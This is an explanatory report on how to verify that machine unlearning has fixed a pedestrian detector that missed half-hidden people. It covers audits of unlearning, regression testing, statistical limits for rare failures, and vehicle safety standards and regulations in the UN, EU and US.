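Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn a photograph labelled "pedestrian". To check the result, an auditor prepares two groups of models. Models in the first group were trained on the photograph and then unlearned it, and they typically give its label a probability p of 0.95. Models in the second group were trained without the photograph and typically give 0.80. The auditor converts each probability to a score, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1. The typical scores are 2.94 and 1.39. Suppose the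 scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model under test gives a probability of 0.94, or a score of 2.75. That score is about 39 times as likely in the first group as in the second, so the photograph probably still influences the model.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo used this kind of comparison to test several unlearning methods on CIFAR-100 in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). In each run, they trained a model on a random half of 4,500 candidate images plus the rest of the dataset, then unlearned that half. The auditor guessed which candidates the model had seen. The team used the share of correct guesses to calculate a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on ε, the measure used in certified removal. An ε of 0 would mean that nobody could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

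The ε was at least 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set, at least 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, and at least 142.5 for a Newton-style update, which has a proof only for convex losses. Even an ε of 10 would be too high for a useful guarantee. The remaining influence also affected accuracy. After fine-tuning, the model classified 59% of the removed images correctly, compared with 53% of test images. A model trained on neither set should do about equally well on both.

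Two methods with proofs that cover deep networks did far better, with lower limits close to zero. But a low result is weaker evidence than a high one, because the auditor may have been too weak to detect what remained. For one of these methods, the limit stayed near zero even when the team set the guaranteed ε to 100,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Results also varied between tasks. Gradient ascent scored only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays.

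For the unlearning methods without proofs, the auditor needed 50 rounds of training and unlearning to establish what scores to expect, then ten more for the test itself. A carmaker that has the resources to do this for a driving model could retrain the model instead.

Another approach is to compare the corrected model with a retrained one. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes how an auditor can compare the two models' accuracy on the removed data or the distance between their outputs. The survey also describes training the corrected model on the removed data again and counting how many passes it needs. If the model relearns the data unusually fast, it probably hadn't forgotten it.

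A developer who used unlearning to avoid retraining may have no retrained model to compare the corrected one with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on a retrained model as generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. Retrained models also differ from each other by chance, so the auditor needs several to know how much difference is normal. Xue and colleagues warn that a model can pass one test of this kind and fail another.

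Bad labels complicate testing in a way that privacy researchers rarely have to consider. If the removed data included photographs of cyclists labeled "pedestrian", the corrected model should label those photographs "pedestrian" less often and "cyclist" more often. A developer who checks only that accuracy on the removed data has fallen could mistake damage to the model for a successful repair, depending on which labels the test uses.

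### Looking inside the model

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show that a dishonest provider can make a model pass tests that examine only its outputs, even though the model keeps what it learned from the data that was supposed to be removed. They propose examining the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for each image.

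Their method runs the removed images through the old and new models and measures four things:

- which of the numbers are most active
- how far the whole list of numbers has moved
- whether the same other images are still its closest neighbours
- how close it still is to images of the same class

Any update changes representations a little, so the method takes the same measurements on an equal number of images that stayed in the training data. It then shuffles images between the removed and retained groups many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. The removal passes only if at least two of the four measures changed clearly more for the removed images.

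Zhou and colleagues report that, in tests on small photographs and on faces, the method was right 98.9% of the time for requests to remove a whole class and 94.9% of the time for requests to remove individual images. The method could help a carmaker check a detector supplier's claim to have removed some data. However, it detects only that the representations changed. An update could completely change how a detector represents half-hidden pedestrians and make it worse at finding them.

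Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that access to every parameter wouldn't be enough to prove which data a developer used, because different data can produce the same parameters. Each training step depends on the average gradient over a small batch of examples. Suppose three photographs have gradients of 2, 4 and 6 for one parameter, and the one with the gradient of 6 is wrongly labelled. Three correctly labelled photographs with gradients of 3, 4 and 5 have the same average, 4, so they would move the parameter by the same amount.

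Matching millions of parameters at once is much harder, but Thudi and colleagues found close substitutes for standard models and datasets. The same finished model could therefore have come from training with or without the bad photograph. They conclude that a developer can only show that it ran a suitable removal procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check this. According to Xue and colleagues, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs can provide such evidence, but both require a lot of extra computation.

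The argument is a serious problem for privacy law but matters less for repairing a car, because two detectors with identical parameters behave identically, whatever data produced them. But if correctly labelled photographs could also have produced a faulty detector, proof that a model could have come from good data alone doesn't show that it is safe.

Removing training data can also create a fault. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can abuse removal requests to make a model unsafe. A developer should therefore test the model after every removal, even if the request looks harmless.

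If a dangerous model passes these audits, the most likely reason is that the developer found only some of the photographs with unlabelled pedestrians. The auditor's comparison models will have trained on the photographs the developer missed and will have the same fault, so the corrected model will behave just like them and pass.

### Is the dangerous error gone?

The most direct test is to run the corrected detector on scenes from the affected domain that the developer used neither to train the model nor to choose the update. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the developer should hold out whole drives instead of single frames.

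People who didn't label the training data should check the test labels, because the original annotators may have skipped the same kinds of pedestrians in the test scenes. The checkers can use later frames to find these pedestrians. For example, once a woman has stepped out from behind a parked van, they can trace her back to the frames in which she was half hidden.

Suppose the old detector found 80 of 200 half-hidden pedestrians in a test and the new one finds 180. With 200 independent examples, a result of 90% is consistent with a true rate of between about 85% and 93%. The detector has almost certainly improved, but the test is too small to distinguish a detector that finds 90% of these pedestrians from one that finds 92%.

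Testing several updates on the same scenes and choosing the best one makes its score too optimistic. If a developer tries ten updates that each find 90% of pedestrians, and their results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 93% on 200 scenes by chance. The developer should keep a second set of scenes for one final test of the chosen update.

Tests on held-out scenes can also miss part of the fault. A developer who collects scenes that resemble a known crash may leave out the conditions in which the detector still fails. If the developer uses the detector itself to search recordings for suitable scenes, the search will tend to leave out the people the detector misses.

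Developers test the corrected model in closed-loop simulation, where it drives a simulated car, because a better score on photographs doesn't show that the car will stop in time. They can replay a near miss hundreds of times without endangering anyone, varying how fast the pedestrian walks, when she steps out and how much of her a van hides, to check whether the model ever brakes too late.

The simulator must produce camera and lidar data realistic enough to test the detector. If it gives the planner a list of the objects in the scene instead, it bypasses the faulty detector, and the test can't show whether the repair worked. Simulated pedestrians may also be easier to recognize than real ones, so a developer should run the old model first. If the old model doesn't fail in the simulated scene, the new model's success in that scene isn't evidence that the repair worked.

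The other road users in a simulation can also be unrealistic. In Ren and colleagues' simulation of takeovers, other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the updated car did. And a simulator covers only the situations that its designers created or took from recordings.

Replaying logged failures avoids artificial images. The developer feeds the sensor recordings of a real failure into the new model and checks what it detects and where it would steer. This works well for testing when the detector first notices a pedestrian, but the recording becomes misleading once the new model would have driven differently, because the images then come from positions the car would not have reached by then. Suppose the new model starts braking at 4 metres per second squared two seconds before the recording ends, while the old one didn't brake. By the end, the car should be 8 metres further back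 than the recording shows and travelling 29 km/h slower.

Replay also can only test failures that somebody noticed and saved, and missed objects often leave no sign. If the developer used the same recordings to repair the model, the model may pass only because it has learned those particular scenes.

Silent running tests the new model on new traffic while a person or the old software controls the car. The model processes live sensor data on the road, and engineers record what it would have done. This shows how it handles the ordinary mix of streets, weather and road users, including situations nobody thought to simulate.

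Errors in the silent model are hard to detect. Engineers can look for moments when it disagrees with the old model or with the driver. But if both models miss the same pedestrian and the driver has no reason to brake, there is no disagreement to investigate. The developer therefore also needs people to check a random sample of recordings in which everything appeared normal. Silent running, like replay, can't test how the new model deals with the results of its own driving.

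These four tests have different weaknesses, so a repair that passes all of them is more credible than one that passes only one. Most of the unlearning experiments on bad data used only the simplest version of the first test, which measures accuracy on held-out images.

### Has anything else become worse?

An update can fix the reported error and break something else. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

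negative flip rate = (cases right before and wrong now) / (all cases)

Suppose a developer tests the original and corrected versions of a driving model on 1,000 scenes. The original misses a pedestrian in 80 of them and the corrected version in 30.

| | New model succeeds | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 910 | 10 | 920 |
| Old model misses | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

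The update fixed 60 scenes and broke 10, so the negative flip rate is 1%. McNemar's test, a standard way of comparing two methods on the same cases, shows whether the overall improvement could be due to chance. It ignores the 930 scenes in which the models had the same result. If the update made no real difference, each of the other 70 scenes would be equally likely to change in either direction, giving about 35 of each. The test statistic is:

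(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 2,500 / 70 ≈ 35.7

By chance, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 35.7 or higher would occur less than once in 100 million times. The improvement is almost certainly real if the scenes are independent. If 50 of the fixed scenes were frames showing the same pedestrian, the evidence would be much weaker.

The update may still be unsafe despite this result. McNemar's statistic would be 35.7 whether the ten new failures involved distant people on the pavement or children crossing in front of the car, so engineers need to look at each one. Some may be errors in the test labels. If several of the real failures involve children at night, the update may have damaged the model's ability to detect them, and those few scenes may be the only sign of a much larger problem. The developer could then collect more scenes of that kind and test both models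 again before deciding whether to release the update.

New failures are common even when the training data has not changed. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both classified 78.3% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would therefore correct errors on about 5.2% of the images and introduce errors on another 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still introduced errors on about 3% of the images.

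Retraining from scratch removes the influence of every example on the developer's list, but it also changes which of the remaining cases the model gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a similar problem when developers go back to a pretrained model and fine-tune it again on updated data. Unlearning starts from the model already in use and usually changes it less, so it might cause fewer negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. That would help a carmaker, but the main experiments on bad data reported average accuracy and didn't count negative flips.

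### Training a model to avoid new failures

Developers can train specifically against negative flips. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a penalty when the new model's outputs move away from the old model's:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + sum over examples of (weight × distance between old and new outputs)

Focal distillation gives more weight to examples that the old model got right, so the new model can still correct the old one's mistakes. When the same small network was trained twice on ImageNet, the second version had a negative flip rate of 6.44%. Focal distillation reduced that rate to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

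This method could undo the repair of a pedestrian detector if applied carelessly. The training code counts the old model as right when its output matches the label. If a photograph's label is missing the box around a pedestrian, the old detector matched the label by failing to detect the pedestrian, and the extra penalty would push the new detector to repeat the error. The developer would have to correct the labels first or not apply the extra penalty to the affected photographs.

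Adding a new class of object can also make a model misclassify objects it previously got right. If a carmaker found that annotators had labelled mobility scooters as cars, it might add a separate class for scooters. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) explain that extra classes shrink the margin, the gap between a model's score for the right class and its next-highest score. A small change in the scores can then produce a wrong answer.

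In an ImageNet experiment by Ricci and colleagues, ordinary training with extra classes caused a negative flip rate of 9.15% on the original classes. They reduced this to 6.09% by giving the new classes a bonus during training, so that the old classes had to achieve a larger lead, and removing the bonus afterwards. The model also learned from both the old model and a newly trained one. The overall error rate hardly changed, at 32.76% compared with 32.88%. A flip rate of 6% would still be far too high for a detector, although these image classifiers distinguish many more classes than a car needs to.

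A model can also become more fragile without failing any ordinary test. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the new model makes mistakes on inputs that someone has slightly altered, while the old model still gets them right. A carmaker could look for this by adding blur, glare or rain to scenes that both versions handle correctly. If the repaired detector finds a pedestrian in a clean image but misses her when a few raindrops land on the camera, it has become worse in a way the original 1,000 scenes wouldn't reveal.

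### What a clean test can show about rare failures

Suppose the corrected car meets 3,000 half-hidden pedestrians and detects every one in time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the car fails with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is approximately e^(−np). It equals 5% when np is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

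95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30. With 3,000 clean encounters, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A fleet with 100 such encounters a day would take a month to collect them, and the result would still be consistent with a failure every ten days. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take 3 million clean encounters, or about 82 years for that fleet. A single failure in 3,000 encounters would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

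The calculation applies only if the test encounters resemble the ones the car will have after release. If all 3,000 took place in daylight, they provide very little evidence of how the car responds to children at night. The count also starts again with each new version of the software, unless the developer has good reason to think earlier results still apply.

Deaths are much rarer than missed detections, so the same problem is worse when testing overall safety. By the 3/n rule, showing that autonomous cars have a death rate of no more than about one per 100 million miles, close to the US average, requires about 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability, depending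 on what the developer wants to show. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

When the report came out, the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec. Fleets are now large enough to make collecting 300 million miles feasible, but 3,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need two years to do it, and developers update their software far more often than that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence before release. They suggested alternatives including simulation, accelerated testing and tests of chosen scenarios, according to GlobalSpec.

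In reply, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, which are more common than deaths, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Seat belts and airbags will continue to prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. From RAND's graph, he estimated that about 1 million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars could cover that in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison, and just as often.

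Crash counts are a surrogate measure, a frequent event that stands in for a rare one. Other surrogates include hard braking and how close the car comes to a pedestrian. Surrogate measures give faster results, but they may not reflect the fault a developer is trying to correct. Most crashes don't involve half-hidden pedestrians, so a car could be dangerous to them and still have a good overall crash rate. Hard braking is an especially poor measure of missed detections, because a car that hasn't detected someone won't brake for them. The distance to the pedestrian is better, provided that something other than the faulty detector measures it.

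Another reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later message about Kalra and Paddock's estimate, argues that engineers should ask how much test driving adds to the confidence they already have. It also mentions work that extends this reasoning to a car that has changed. Suppose earlier tests of a detector justify as much confidence as 6,000 clean encounters would. After another 3,000 clean encounters, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 3/9,000, or about 0.03%. But if the update changed how the detector represents pedestrians, some or all of that earlier confidence may no longer be justified. The message acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the engineers' initial confidence, which they would have to justify in the safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough.

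Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 3/n rule's cautious upper limit as if it were the best estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose long experience shows that the old detector fails in 0.05% of encounters, while the new one has had no failures in 3,000. A developer who compared 0.05% with the new detector's upper limit of 0.1% would keep the old one, even if everything known about the repair suggested that the new one was safer. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information, which also means being open about how much of the conclusion depends on judgement.

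Simulation can supply far more encounters than any fleet. A developer could run 3 million of them and, if the car never failed, claim a failure rate below one in a million, but that limit would hold only in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out one real encounter in 1,000, perhaps because it has no pedestrians in dark clothing on wet roads at night. If the car failed in all of those, its real failure rate would be about 0.1%, a thousand times the simulated limit. More simulations wouldn't reveal what is missing, so the developer would still need recordings from real roads.

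## What safety standards and regulators ask of a changed model

The main standards and rules for automated vehicles don't appear to mention unlearning. They focus on how a changed car behaves and how well the developer can justify its claims about that behaviour, so a detector corrected by unlearning would need much the same evidence as a retrained one. Unlearning could make a corrected model quicker to train, but not to test or approve.

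### Faults, and unsafe behaviour without a fault

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety. It deals with malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a detector's parameters or a bug that drops pedestrians from the list sent to the planner.

A detector that ignores half-hidden pedestrians because annotators didn't label them is doing what it was trained to do. Its hardware and code work as designed, so it isn't malfunctioning in this sense. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger, where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situations it meets.

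ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. All three documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires them. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed performance requirements for AI systems, because AI has too many uses in cars and is changing too quickly. Each developer has to build a safety argument for its own system. ISO says the document concentrates on machine learning but does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A developer could therefore use unlearning, but would have to justify the choice.

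### Dataset errors under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through an example of applying ISO/PAS 8800. The standard requires developers to look for weaknesses in their datasets, find the root causes and work out whether the weaknesses could make the system break a safety requirement. Developers must then specify how they will prevent or reduce each weakness. They must also be able to revise the dataset when problems appear in service.

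*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this analysis. In a hazard and operability study, experts apply prompts such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For pedestrian labels, "no" might suggest missing boxes, "less" too few night-time photographs, and "wrong" cyclists labelled as pedestrians. A fault tree works backwards from a known hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, to possible causes in the data. These methods can show a developer what to look for, but the developer still needs an audit to find out how many boxes are missing.

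Hawkins' example is a detector for stop signs. When a sign is within 80 metres on the car's planned path, the model must detect it in the correct location in 95% of frames. Its mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over classes, must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when half of the sign is hidden. Annotators must draw each box around the whole sign even if part of it is hidden, and someone checks a random sample of the boxes. People who didn't develop the model create the final test set. Similar rules for pedestrians could prevent many of the missing labels.

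A detector could meet the 95% requirement and still miss some objects completely. If a test includes 20 signs, each visible in 50 frames, a detector could miss one sign in all 50 of its frames and still pass by detecting the others in the remaining 950. A pedestrian detector could also pass while missing everyone behind a parked van, if those people appeared in less than 5% of the frames. Hawkins does start from the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, and notes that engineers can specify how many frames of detection each sign needs. A requirement for pedestrians should likewise count people and set a separate target for half-hidden ones.

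ISO/PAS 8800 calls for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument after release. Its contents list includes a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, but none on unlearning. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the industry's usual repair as a loop in which developers find labelling errors or wrong predictions, relabel the data, retrain the model and release it again. Unlearning would replace only the retraining step.

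Unlearning would also make the records more complicated. Another engineer could reproduce a retrained model from the corrected dataset, the training code and its settings. To reproduce an unlearned model, the engineer would also need the original dataset, the list of removed examples, the unlearning method and its settings, and the order of any earlier updates. A carmaker that repaired the same detector ten times this way would have to keep the records of all ten repairs.

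### The safety case after an update

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case. It lists topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. The developer has to keep the safety case up to date, so after changing the product they must work out which claims the change affects and whether the old evidence still supports them.

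The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the developer claims that the detector finds 99% of half-hidden pedestrians in time, but checks of recordings from the fleet show that it finds only 97%. The developer would have to investigate and revise the safety case even if no car had hit anyone.

It is harder to work out what an update affects in a neural network than in ordinary software. An engineer may be able to show that a change to the parking code can't affect motorway driving, but an unlearning step can change parameters that the detector uses for many kinds of object. Selective Synaptic Dampening has had side effects on small image classifiers, so a carmaker has good reason to retest the whole detector.

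### UN and EU approval

In most major markets outside the United States, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Many countries, including some well beyond Europe, base these approvals on regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing software updates, keep track of which software each vehicle has, and determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. The regulation applies whatever method produced the new parameters.

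A UN document on AI in vehicle safety systems addresses changed models more directly. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again and release as a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. An unlearned model would presumably count as a new version too, since its parameters have also changed. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists poor documentation and traceability among the risks. The working group plans to submit a formal version in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

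The UN has also written a regulation for systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, including those that can hand control back to a driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring after release, and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk and that their simulators are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human.

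This regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. Under that procedure, it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected it to do so about a month after the UN forum adopted it in June 2026.

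The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, a co-chair of the group that drafted them said, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This leaves room for new repair methods, but it makes the outcome depend on how well assessors can judge the developer's argument. In a paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised the related concern that end-to-end systems make it harder to find the root cause of an accident. A developer who can't find the cause has little basis for choosing what to unlearn.

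Monitoring a model in service could reveal a failed repair if the developer measures the right things. European Commission research tested whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832. Neither measurement would reveal the failure if it came from the same detector that had missed a pedestrian.

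The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU. It remains in force, and its latest consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text suggested a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving. Test driving alone could hardly show that each new version of a detector meets that target. Cars whose drivers must keep supervising them come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has sections on identifying software and modifying an approved vehicle type.

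### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles before sale, and no federal safety standard sets a minimum performance for pedestrian detectors in self-driving cars. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless testing or service.

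A carmaker could therefore release an unlearned detector without first showing NHTSA the evidence. But if the carmaker or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, the carmaker must report it and fix it free of charge. The carmaker can do this with an over-the-air software update, which still counts as a recall. NHTSA can then investigate whether the fix worked, as it did after Waymo's school-bus update.

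Under US law, the test of a repair is whether it removes the defect, so unlearning would have the same status as relabelling, retraining or a new hand-written rule. The US system lets a carmaker release a good repair quickly, but it also means other road users may be the first to encounter a bad one.

The United States has backed the UN's work on automated driving. The UN drew up a separate global technical regulation for countries that don't use its approval system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft emphasized a safety case rather than setting a single performance threshold. NHTSA would have to adopt such requirements through its own rulemaking before they became binding on US carmakers.

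NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, testing, and improvements made after a car enters service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of NHTSA's presentation.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to a device before the developer makes them. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make the planned changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps the same intended use.

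The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and expects to find small tumours in some training scans labelled "healthy".

Its description would limit the change to reducing the influence of scans that radiologists have found to be mislabeled. It could cap removals at, for example, 2% of the training set per update, and exclude new scanner types and patient groups. A description such as "improving accuracy by unlearning" would be too vague for the FDA to evaluate.

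The protocol would specify how the company decides that a label is wrong. Two radiologists might read each suspect scan without seeing the old label, with a third settling disagreements. The radiologists would also read a random sample of the remaining scans to estimate how many errors the company had missed. The protocol would also specify the unlearning method, its settings, its stopping rule, and when the company must abandon unlearning and retrain the model.

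The protocol would also set the tests in advance. Suppose a sealed test set has 400 small tumours. The current version finds 300 of them, and the protocol requires an update to find at least 330. If the update finds 45 that the old version missed but misses 15 that it found, it reaches 330. Radiologists would still have to examine those 15 cases. If most were the same rare type of tumour, the protocol should prevent release even though the total had improved. The protocol would also need separate limits for false alarms and for each important patient group, as well as a procedure for telling hospitals about the new version and going back to the old one.

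The impact assessment would compare the updated software with the current version. The main benefit would be fewer missed tumours. The risks would include more false alarms, and the loss of useful examples if the wrongly labelled scans also showed unusual anatomy. The company would also have to consider repeated updates, because small losses of accuracy could add up to a large one.

As with missing boxes, training on corrected labels may be a better change to include in such a plan than unlearning. Unlearning would suit scans whose correct label nobody can establish, perhaps because the patient never had a follow-up examination.

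A similar plan could suit a carmaker that regularly finds missing boxes. Regulation No. 156 already allows updates without a new approval if they don't affect what the authority approved, whether or not the manufacturer described them in advance. A plan would be less useful for unforeseen faults, because the developer has to describe the type of change before it knows about the particular error.

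### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned data.

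These duties mostly don't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to EU vehicle-approval law, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Carmakers would have to meet versions of Articles 10 and 15 if the Commission includes them in future approval rules.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. The duties will not automatically apply to cars on either date.

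*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) examines where unlearning could help developers comply with the Act. It interprets Article 10 as a duty about the dataset, so changing the trained model can't remedy a breach. If a dataset lacks bounding boxes around half-hidden pedestrians, the developer has to fix the dataset even if an unlearned detector now finds them. The paper says it is unclear whether a developer who has fixed the data must also remove the old data's influence from the model. If so, unlearning could be cheaper than retraining.

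Marino and colleagues see a more direct use under Article 15, where the aim is sufficient accuracy. The developer wouldn't need to guarantee that every trace of the data had gone, as it might for privacy. It might not need to find all the bad data either, if removing part of it raised accuracy enough. They acknowledge evidence that removing only part can backfire, and think finding the bad data is probably the largest obstacle.

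They also write that approximate unlearning shouldn't be expected to produce higher accuracy than retraining without the bad data. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but gradient ascent did better than retraining in Santana and Cordeiro's experiment with out-of-class images, and Potion did better than retraining on the retain set when only some of the poisoned images had been identified.

Marino and colleagues also note that unlearning can't correct a bias caused by missing data. They conclude that current methods mostly fail against poisoned data. That conclusion is too pessimistic for simple backdoors but fits the results for nearly invisible attacks. They call on lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply. This would remove some legal uncertainty, but a regulator would still need evidence that a particular repair had worked.

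### A safety case for one pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker has used unlearning to correct a detector that missed half-hidden pedestrians, and wants to release it for city streets with a speed limit of 40 km/h. At that speed, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. The carmaker might therefore require the detector to find at least 99% of half-hidden pedestrians from at least 16 metres away.

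The main claim would be that the car with the updated detector is acceptably safe on those streets. The carmaker could divide this claim into six smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement gives the car enough time to stop | Braking tests and simulation | Wet roads may lengthen the stopping distance |
| Missing boxes caused the detector's misses | Tests of models trained with and without the boxes | A camera or tracking fault may also have contributed |
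| The carmaker understands which photographs have the fault | Independent audit of random photographs | The audit may be too small to reveal every pattern |
| The updated detector meets the requirement | New encounters, labelled by people who didn't label the training data | The test may leave out conditions in which the detector still fails |
| The update caused no dangerous new errors | Comparisons with the old model, simulation and silent running | Harm to a small group may go unnoticed |
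| The car can limit the harm from any remaining fault | Lidar, lower speeds beside parked vans, and monitoring in service | Missed pedestrians may leave no sign in the records |

None of these claims says that the bad data's influence has gone, although a removal audit could help to explain why an update failed.

The third claim is probably the weakest. The fourth depends on it because the carmaker uses its understanding of the fault to choose both what to unlearn and which situations to test. If the carmaker has overlooked faulty night photographs, it may also leave night scenes out of the test.

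A random audit can check the carmaker's list of faulty photographs, but a small one leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the carmaker searches 2,000 random photographs and finds 20 with missing boxes, of which 12 were already on its list. The best estimate is that it had identified 60% of the faulty photographs, but the true share could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Searching 20,000 photographs and finding the same proportions would narrow the range to about 53% to 67%, but the search would take about 400 hours at the speed of the KITTI annotators.

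If several of the eight photographs that weren't on the list showed night scenes, the carmaker would have to keep the cars off the road after dark until it had extended both the repair and the test to night driving.
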